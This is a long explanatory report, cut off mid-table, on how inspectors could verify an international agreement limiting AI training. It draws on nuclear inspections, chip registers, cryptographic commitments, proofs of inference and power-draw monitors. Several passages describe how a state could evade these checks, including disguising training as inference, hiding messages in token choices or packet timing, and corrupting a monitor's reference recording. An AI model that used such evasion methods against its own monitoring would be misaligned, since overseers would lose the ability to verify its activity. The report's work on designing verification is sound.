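### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections of its nuclear material. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing large electromagnets to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors' job was to check the declared material, and they did not search those buildings. Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed this method, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient.

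After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. An Iraqi defector described the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and American satellite images showed crews moving large objects between sites. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Later that year they found documents on nuclear bomb design. The informant, the satellites and the inspectors all contributed to the discovery, but the inspectors had this access only because Iraq had lost the war.

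Iraq's second plan shows why timing matters. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting and build one bomb before anyone could respond. Bombing in January 1991 ended the work before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium. Inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

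In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger rules that states can choose to accept. States that accept it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual ones, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for other buildings at a site where they are already working. They can also take samples from surfaces, air, soil and water. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar rights from the start, so that during a visit to a declared data centre they could ask to see the building next door.

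The Additional Protocol did not end the need for informants. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz, though Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol at the time.

Intelligence agencies can also report a hidden programme that does not exist, as they did in Iraq. In 2002 the American and British governments said that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, relying partly on informants who were wrong or lying. IAEA inspectors returned and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search later found no such programme either. Large rewards for reporting secret AI projects could also attract false reports, so inspectors would need time to check them and governments would have to wait for the results.

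### How several weak methods add up

Methods that each miss many hidden projects can still find most of them in combination. Suppose that satellite analysts have a 50% chance of finding a project, chip accountants 40% and informants 30%. If the methods are independent, the project escapes only when all three fail:

chance of escape = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The combined chance of detection is therefore 79%. A fourth independent method with a 30% chance would raise it to 85%.

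In practice the methods are unlikely to be independent, because a state that hides its project well from one is likely to hide it well from the others. It may have excellent security throughout, or may have planned the project years before the agreement. Suppose a third of hidden projects are so well protected that all three methods fail. If the methods detect 75%, 60% and 45% of the remaining projects, their average success rates across all hidden projects are still 50%, 40% and 30%.

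| How the methods' failures are related | Combined chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Independent | 79% |
| A third of projects escape all three methods | 63% |
| The weaker methods find only projects that satellites also find | 50% |

Inspectors can reduce this problem by choosing methods that fail for different reasons. A state that buries its data centre to hide it from satellites has to employ more construction workers, and each of them might talk. If it keeps its staff small, it may have to use an existing building, where outsiders may notice the change. Inspectors in Iraq instead visited the same declared buildings repeatedly, and more such visits would hardly have improved their chance of finding the magnets.

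Detection also has to come in time. If the chance of discovery over a whole year is 79% and the risk is the same every month, the chance of discovering a project depends heavily on how long it lasts.

| Time available for discovery | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| One month | 12% |
| Six months | 54% |
| One year | 79% |
| Two years | 96% |

Building a data centre takes a year or more, which gives investigators a good chance of discovering the project before training starts. A state that already had a finished building and a store of chips, however, could complete a run in one month. Rahman expects violators to favour shorter runs because the risk of discovery grows with time. But a shorter run needs more chips to perform the same computation, and therefore more money, electricity and probably staff.

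The figure for two years is too optimistic if some projects can escape every detection method. If a third of them can, the chance of discovery would never exceed 67%, however long investigators look. Governments would also need time to confirm a discovery, accuse the other state and agree on a response, so a correct report that arrived a week before the end of a training run might be too late.

### Distributed training and its countermeasures

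Rahman simulated training runs split across many sites. He found that a developer could exceed the proposed limits while keeping every site too small to need registration, although this would cost more than using one data centre. He then rated six countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Effect against private groups | Effect against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
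| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. He rejects caps on internet speed because they would harm ordinary users, and thinks monitoring traffic would reveal little because most of it is encrypted.

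A chip register is especially useful here because distributed training is inefficient. A hidden project would need more chips than it would in a single data centre, so more of them would have to be missing from the register. If most chips also reported their location, inspectors could see where they were and would notice if a large group stopped reporting. But most existing chips lack this feature, and manufacturers cannot always add it later. This gap will last until those chips wear out or become obsolete.

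The second measure closes a gap in MIRI's draft treaty, which originally limited the speed of unregistered clusters but not their memory. Memory restricts the size of the model that a site can train. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit equal to that of 16 H100s. A violator would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. According to MIRI's summary, the change "nearly doubles" the cost, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. A government could still afford to cheat in either case, so the main benefit is that there would be more sites that investigators might find.

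More sites also require more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of these workers could report what they saw. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training. But a programme run by one country cannot easily reach workers in another, so he gives it a low rating against states.

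Challenge inspections could expose a whole network, because equipment or records at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because otherwise the operator could carry on at those not yet inspected.

MIRI concludes that its countermeasures make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman's own ratings support that conclusion better for private groups than for states, against which he rates no measure higher than medium. He argues that the measures would work in combination, but his ratings are his own judgement and aren't based on detection rates. A register, location checks and a memory rule also all work less well against chips that a state hid before the register began. Whistleblowers and intelligence would have to make up for that, and both are harder to use against a closed and well-organised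 state.

### When would a state decide not to cheat?

An agreement can work without certain detection if the risk of being caught is enough to stop states from trying. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described such cheats in 2007 and called them "covert adversaries". A covert adversary is willing to break the rules but wants to avoid being caught. In its simplest form, the condition for deterring one is:

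chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If being caught cheating would cost a state $100 billion in lost trade and other penalties, a 79% chance of detection would deter it from cheating for any gain below $79 billion. A 12% chance would deter it only if the gain were below $12 billion.

This version assumes that the state keeps its gain even if others catch it. If they catch it early enough to stop the project, it gains only when it escapes, and the condition becomes:

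chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain

With the same penalty, a 79% chance of detection would now deter the state from any hidden project that gains it less than about $376 billion. Early detection is therefore a much stronger deterrent than late detection.

A decisive lead over every rival could be worth far more than that. If a government valued it at $10 trillion, a hundred times the penalty, only a chance of early detection above 99% would deter it. None of the combinations described above comes close to that within a year. A government expecting such a prize might also stop caring whether others caught it, as long as it finished first. It would then no longer be a covert adversary. North Korea, for example, openly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

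Other states could raise the penalty for cheating. In *AI 2040*, countries deliberately enter what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a state that cheats risks losing its data centres. That might deter a government that fines or trade sanctions could not, but it also makes false accusations much more dangerous.

An agreement could also reduce what a state gains from a hidden project. Under Plan A, declared AI continues to improve slowly. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage in those conditions, because the declared projects would have far more computing power. Under a complete halt, the same project might pull ahead. Over ten years, it might find methods that needed ten or a hundred times less computation, and it could then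 be only a few years from automating AI research completely.

A critic in the same discussion favoured a stricter plan that would destroy chip factories and many existing chips, and was less worried about cheating. The critic put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%, and expected other states to bomb any project they uncovered. Hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after five years, with no factories to make replacements. A state that wanted to turn its secret AI into military power would probably have to build robots, drones and more data centres, which others would notice. This last argument is weaker for uses that need no factories, such as breaking into computer networks.

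The critic also thought that governments willing to take such drastic steps would be too afraid of AI to build it in secret. Another participant replied that governments this afraid would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to go slightly beyond it to gain power.

Fear of a rival's secret project could also lead a government to start its own as insurance, even if it didn't want to be first. Better detection would weaken that motive too, because a government that expects to find its rival's hidden project has less need for its own.

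## How could a declared workload be checked?

Once inspectors know about a data centre, its owner can report what the chips have been doing, such as a month of inference or a training run below the threshold. To check this report, inspectors need evidence that the owner cannot rewrite. In most proposals, the owner hands over a fingerprint of each record as the work happens. Later, an auditor picks some records at random, has the work rerun and checks whether the results match.

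Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment. A computer makes it with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the record from the string, but anyone who receives the record later can repeat the calculation and compare the two strings. If the owner has changed even one letter, the new string will be completely different. A commitment can't show that the original record was true, so auditors also need the reruns.

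### Shavit's scheme of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a five-step scheme that later designs build on. A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every training step. The numbers in that piece depend on the whole run so far, including the starting weights, the settings and the order of the data. A copy of the piece is therefore evidence of how the developer trained the model.

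1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses the chip. It copies the weights to the developer's own storage and keeps a fingerprint of them.
2. The developer saves a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) from regular intervals. Inspectors receive only fingerprints of the transcript.
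3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply the transcript that leads to it. A cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's.
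5. If the results match, software on the same cluster uses the transcript to check whether the run broke the rules.

The pauses have to be random because a developer who knew when one was coming could load innocent weights just beforehand. The trusted cluster doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the cluster reruns ten of them, the check takes 1% as much computation as the training did.

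Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. The figures assume H100 chips working at full speed.

| Size of run | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

They apply to runs at least twice the size shown. Weights from the first half of such a run prove nothing, because the developer could have stopped at the limit.

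Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip examinations a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. By the same method, checking those chips would take about 150 inspectors for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 1,500 for MIRI's limit of 10^24.

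### What Shavit left unsolved

Shavit's design leaves a list of open problems. The hardest is ensuring that a transcript is genuine, since a developer might invent a harmless one that leads to the same weights. The idea of rerunning segments came from earlier methods for proving who had trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool those methods. A cheating state would be in a stronger position than the forgers in that research because it would know the true transcript and might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run.

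One remedy is for the developer to commit to the data and settings before training starts. It can't then construct a false transcript that ends in the sampled weights, because those weights don't exist yet. But this is difficult with reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody has the data in advance.

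Firmware cannot easily tell whether a chip is training a model or doing something unrelated, such as simulating the climate, so owners would have to exempt some chips from logging. A state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to spot the physical damage. A state could also persuade the chipmaker to build in a secret way to switch off the logging. As with location checks, many older chips lack the necessary security features.

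### Recorders on the network cables

Later designs try to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain why such a chip is hard to obtain, citing a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that concluded no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. An attacker can alter a few transistors or swap a component inside the package, and a software update can't repair either change.

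One proposal is to record the data that enters and leaves the building. A device on the data centre's external cables would intercept every message, make a fingerprint of its contents and send only the fingerprint to the auditor. The owner would keep the messages. If the auditor later asked about a fingerprint, the owner would have to produce the matching message and show that declared work explains it.

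The owner needs to know that the device sends the auditor only fingerprints. The design therefore uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre between two outputs, one for the auditor and one for the owner. The owner can recalculate every fingerprint from its own copy of the messages, and would notice if the device sent anything else.

The auditor, conversely, worries that the owner might smuggle out results inside ordinary traffic. Network messages carry some arbitrary numbers, such as the starting number for counting packets, and a sender could use these as a code or encode information in the tiny delays between messages. The device evens out the timing and overwrites the arbitrary numbers with random ones. To generate the random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them,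 so neither side can steer the result.

The owner would have to store a lot of data, though not an impossible amount. Chatbot services often send each token in its own small package, which adds about 200 bytes. A site producing a million tokens a second would therefore have to store around 17 terabytes of replies a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a model, or anything it produced, out of the building, but would not stop anyone from training one inside. The plan also depends on guards and inspectors, because one unrecorded cable or a disk in someone's pocket would defeat it. The group is also working on a version with recorders on the cables between servers, which could capture some of the computation.

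### A facility that both sides can trust

The auditor cannot take the messages away to rerun the work, because the messages contain customers' data and the developer's secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya published by MIRI, describes a secure facility for the reruns. The auditor relies on the facility to report the result accurately, and the owner relies on it to reveal nothing else.

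Neither side would accept a facility full of the other's computers, so Cankaya proposes doing the same calculation on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results. To falsify a result, a cheat would have to compromise all the machines in the same way. The machines would have no outside connection, and simple devices would let only an answer leave the room, in a form both sides had agreed beforehand. Confidential data would not leave the guarded site, even encrypted. The two sides would still have to agree on how much the answer may reveal about the developer's methods.

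Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with 100,000 H100s, or about $5 billion of hardware, that means less than $500 million, and ideally less than $50 million.

The draft also sets a more ambitious goal than most proposals. Cankaya expects that knowing a training run's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to tell whether a state was secretly developing or using AI. Cankaya therefore proposes that the system identify every pass of data through a model, along with the chips and time it used. An auditor could then check compliance with many kinds of rule, including a list of permitted models. Checking only a training threshold would require less evidence, so negotiators who wanted nothing more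 could settle for a simpler system.

### How many records must an auditor rerun?

If a share f of the records is false and the auditor reruns s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If a fraction f of the records is false, an auditor who reruns s records chosen at random will find no false ones with probability (1 − f)^s. If 1% of the records are false, an auditor who does 300 reruns has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one.

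| Share of records that are false | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of reruns an auditor needs depends on the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of records. But a violation of a given size is a smaller share of a larger site, so it takes more reruns to detect. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s hides a run of 10^25 FLOP by spreading it over a year. The run would need only 800 chips, or 0.8% of the site, and the auditor would need about 370 reruns. On average, the first false record would turn up after 125 reruns, about a third of the way through the year. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the auditor would need about 3,700 reruns.

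These figures assume that every record covers the same amount of computation. If records vary in size, an owner could put the whole secret run into a few very large ones and hope that the auditor never picks them. Auditors can prevent this by making each record's chance of selection proportional to its size. They must also choose only after the owner has committed to all the records, and in a way the owner can't predict.

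A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya points out that cosmic rays can flip a bit in a chip's memory and that the checking software may misjudge an unusual case. If one honest record in 1,000 failed for such reasons, an audit of 300 records would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating a mismatch, perhaps starting with a second rerun of the same record, so that a cheat couldn't blame every failure on a malfunction.

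Sampling also can't detect work that the owner never recorded. If a developer truthfully records what 60% of its chips do and omits the rest, every rerun will match, however many the auditor does. Shavit's scheme partly protects against this because inspectors choose from a list of chips, and each chip makes its own log. An auditor who samples from the owner's records has to account for the remaining chip time by other means, such as power sensors or checks on the chips' memory.

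### Why two chips give different answers

A rerun on AI chips often doesn't produce exactly the same numbers as the original. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

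An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers at once, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order can vary with the type of chip, the version of the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. When a model gives two words almost the same probability, these tiny differences may change which one it picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. In training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences between two copies of the same run grow.

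Shavit would allow for this by passing a rerun segment if the difference between the two checkpoints is smaller than an agreed tolerance. But any tolerance leaves some room to cheat. If auditors accept either of two almost equally likely words, a developer can encode a secret message in the choice between them. Suppose this leaks a tenth of a bit per token. A site that produces a million tokens a second could then leak 12.5 kilobytes a second. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years, which is much too slow, but the leak would be fast enough for a short description of a new training method.

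Engineers can also remove the differences by making the software add numbers in a fixed order. The AI developers DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already do this in their own training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%. The trusted facility would then need the same type of chip as the data centre, or software that imitates that chip's rounding on a different chip.

Imitation is slower, but checking only a sample of the records keeps the computation manageable. If each rerun took ten times as much computation as the original work, a facility with 1% of the site's computing power could still recheck 0.1% of the work. At a site with ten million records a month, that would be 10,000 reruns, enough for a 95% chance of detecting at least one false record if only 0.03% were false.

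Checking inference is easier than checking training. A model generates a reply one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the reply can run all of it through the model at once and see whether each token is one the model would have produced. This can be up to a hundred times faster than generating the reply. Checking training has no such shortcut, and it requires the facility to save checkpoints that may each take up terabytes.

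### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data and without anyone repeating the work. The owner's computer writes out the steps of the calculation as a table of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. It then encodes the table so that one wrong step spoils a large part of the encoded version, and commits to that version. The checker needs to look at only a few randomly chosen places in it to be almost certain of finding any error. Random numbers mixed into the table ensure that those places reveal nothing about the data.

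In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model has answered them, but also as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. The company running a model publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then prove that a reply came from exactly those weights without revealing them.

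Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly released Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The table gives the results reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
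| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72 times the chip time, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, without an AI chip |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |

Proof systems have improved quickly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a 2025 preprint whose proof system needed 150 seconds per token for a model with only 8 billion weights, although it ran on a single processor core instead of an AI chip.

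Proving every reply would still take far too much computing power. A service running on 10,000 H100s would need at least 720,000 more. But FlashProve can produce its proofs after the fact, so an auditor could demand them for a random sample of replies. If the service set aside computing power equal to 1% of what it uses for inference, it could prove about one reply in 7,200. With 100 million replies a month, that would be nearly 14,000 proofs, enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one false reply if 0.02% of them were false.

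The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious obstacle. That is roughly 750 words for the question and answer together, and a cheat could hide false records among longer requests. According to noze, the start-up Attestable announced a similar system in August 2026 that handles about 16,000 tokens, but the company describes its speed measurements as alpha results. Even 16,000 tokens is short for AI agents, which may read whole collections of documents.

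FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that their method accepts only true statements. Pogorelec explains that they don't promise that the method in their paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A mistake there should not let a false proof through if the checking program is sound, but it could reveal something about the weights.

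According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that cryptographic proofs could, among other uses, help regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A proof can confirm this only for the replies it covers, so a company could prove every reply and still train a model on its other chips. FlashProve also does not prove training. In 2023 Shavit ruled out such cryptographic methods for large training runs because they were too inefficient, and Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

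Proofs of inference may still be ready sooner than other tools because companies have their own reasons to want them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof would show customers that they are getting the model outside experts tested, and would help developers notice tampering by an insider.

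### Should an agreement allow only inference at first?

Researchers disagree about which kind of check to develop first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification requires that monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification lets developers continue to train within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and auditors check that they comply.

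Inference is easier to check than training, where each step depends on every earlier one. A reply depends only on the finished weights, the software and the user's text, so an auditor can recreate it with a handful of chips. Under an inference-only rule, auditors also do not have to measure the size of a run. They only need to confirm that a permitted model would have produced everything that leaves the site.

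*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues for measures such as recomputing outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the traffic's capacity remains for hidden messages, or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Either would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and the author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. Installing the measures might also take a year, so governments would have about two years in total to prepare something better. This estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up research, which is doubtful now that AI companies are automating so much of it.

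David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Verification tools would let them start again, and an inference-only system would be enough to restore services to customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for the AI Futures Project's plan will take one to two years to prepare. That plan starts with inference-only checks and adds verified training later.

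The main objection is that inference can help to make better models. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a developer can use inference internally as part of a more complex training programme. A permitted model can write millions of worked solutions at a monitored site, and all of them will pass an audit because the permitted model did write them. The developer can then use them to train a new model at a hidden site, or wait until the pause ends. Permitted models can also write code and design experiments for their own successors.

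Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Governments could then limit the share that goes to AI research without stopping it. Lifland objects to any plan that only delays training runs, because research on better methods would continue. Other states could steal those methods during the delay, and AI might advance suddenly once training resumed and the accumulated improvements were used.

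In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a hypothetical company that cuts the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They admit that their basic method, which relies on the company's own logs, would not withstand determined cheating. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures.

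An error of that size might be acceptable for slowing research down, but not for enforcing a training threshold. If it let a company with a million H100-equivalents misreport 6% of its computing power, the company would have 60,000 chips to use as it liked. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in five days and a 10^26 FLOP run in seven weeks.

Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though Lui does not call it useless. The treaty proposals with a numerical limit support this warning, because they would let developers keep training below the limit, and inference-only tools could not check those runs. Governments could combine inference-only verification with checks on training by allowing training at a few designated sites and only inference at all the others. Auditors would then need the expensive reruns of training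 only at the designated sites, but they would also have to monitor what the inference sites sent there.

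## How could inspectors rule out other work in a known building?

Even when every rerun matches, a data centre's owner may have used some of the chips for unreported work. Inspectors therefore need other evidence that the chips were too busy for a secret training run, or that the building could not have supported one.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the time the chips had available with the time the declared work needed. The owner tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains. Cankaya and colleagues use the same reasoning when they combine network recorders with reruns. If inspectors confirm enough declared work, the cluster had no time for other work.

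Inspectors can easily calculate that 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. It is harder to establish how many of those hours the declared work needed, because that depends on utilisation. Suppose the owner declares 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of inference at 30% utilisation. At that rate, the work would have kept every chip busy all month. If the chips actually achieved 40%, the work took only three quarters of the month. The table shows how much training the chips could have done in the remaining hours, at 40% utilisation.

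| True utilisation of the declared work | Chip-hours it needed | Chip-hours left over | Possible hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2 million | None | None |
| 31% | 7.0 million | 0.2 million | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 35% | 6.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 5.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

An error of five percentage points would hide a run larger than MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 90% of the chip-hours at this site, and about 99% at a site with ten times as many chips.

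*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up each customer's computation from allocation logs and billing records, assuming a standard utilisation where nobody measured it. This could expose a customer who trains an oversized model on rented chips, since the company has little reason to lie for the customer. But a government that controlled the company could have it falsify both the logs and the bills.

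Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by rerunning some of the declared work on the same type of chip and timing it. But a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so some of its arithmetic circuits sit idle even when it does only the declared work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests accounting for memory instead, because a second model would not fit if the declared model and its users' conversations filled nearly all the memory.

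The post sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of the computation or memory. Its author assumes that a developer might have about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres anyway, and would gain little by hiding a similar amount in a declared one. That target is reasonable for slowing AI development but too loose to enforce a low training threshold. At the 10,000-chip site, 5% of the chip-hours would provide 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month, and a violator would pass MIRI's limit in about two months. The author knew of no prototype that reached the target, but later added that accounting for memory was probably workable.

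### How much work could a power meter miss?

Every calculation takes energy, and inspectors can put their own meter on the power cable, outside the owner's control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation even a perfect meter would miss. Their limit comes from a division:

greatest hidden work = energy that honest work might not have used ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

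In measurements on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Inspectors who see only the total energy use have to accept that the declared work might have used the higher amount. If it used the lower amount, the difference could have powered other work, at as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

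In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because Kimpson and colleagues count capacity in 16-bit operations, and an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case requires everything to favour the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

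Extra restrictions make the meter much more useful. In the strictest case, which includes rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, an operator could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 29 days. A meter combined with reruns could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP at such a site, but not one of 10^24. The measurements come from a single type of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues took them in the laboratory with the chip's built-in energy counter, not an external meter.

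### Recognising training from its current

Moment-to-moment changes in power use are more informative than the total. Training repeats the same steps, and a chip's power use changes in a recognisable way when it adjusts the model's weights.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests on one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four, but less for the fourth, which a developer trying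 to evade detection would probably choose.

Another approach is to fit a model only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar and inspectors wouldn't need to anticipate any disguise. Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around a power cable that picks up changes in the current without touching the circuit. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an AI chip as it sat idle, ran inference or trained a model. Training counted as prohibited and the rest as permitted.

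The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This shows that the monitor rarely fails under these conditions, although one that missed 1.5% of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 188.

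The monitor relies on a complete and accurate recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the reference recording, the monitor can treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training later while raising no alarms on permitted work, so nobody would notice the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, or make it themselves on a chip of the same type running work they had chosen.

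The method is also better suited to agreements that forbid any training on the chip than to those that allow training below a threshold. If some training is allowed, the reference recording would have to include it, and the current from one chip doesn't show whether that chip is part of a small permitted run or a large banned one.

### What happens with 10,000 chips?

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,140 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours per chip, or about 30 to 6,300 an hour across 10,000 chips.

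Inspectors could make the monitor less sensitive. To get only one false alarm a week from the whole site, they would need a setting at which each chip triggered a false alarm only about once every 190 years. Kimpson's recordings are far too short to show how much hidden training the monitor would miss at that setting.

A training run lasts weeks, so inspectors could also wait a few hours for repeated alarms. If false alarms occur at random, a chip has about an 11% chance of raising at least one in any given hour. The table shows how many of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would be flagged under a stricter rule.

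| Rule for reporting a chip | Honest chips reported |
|---|---|
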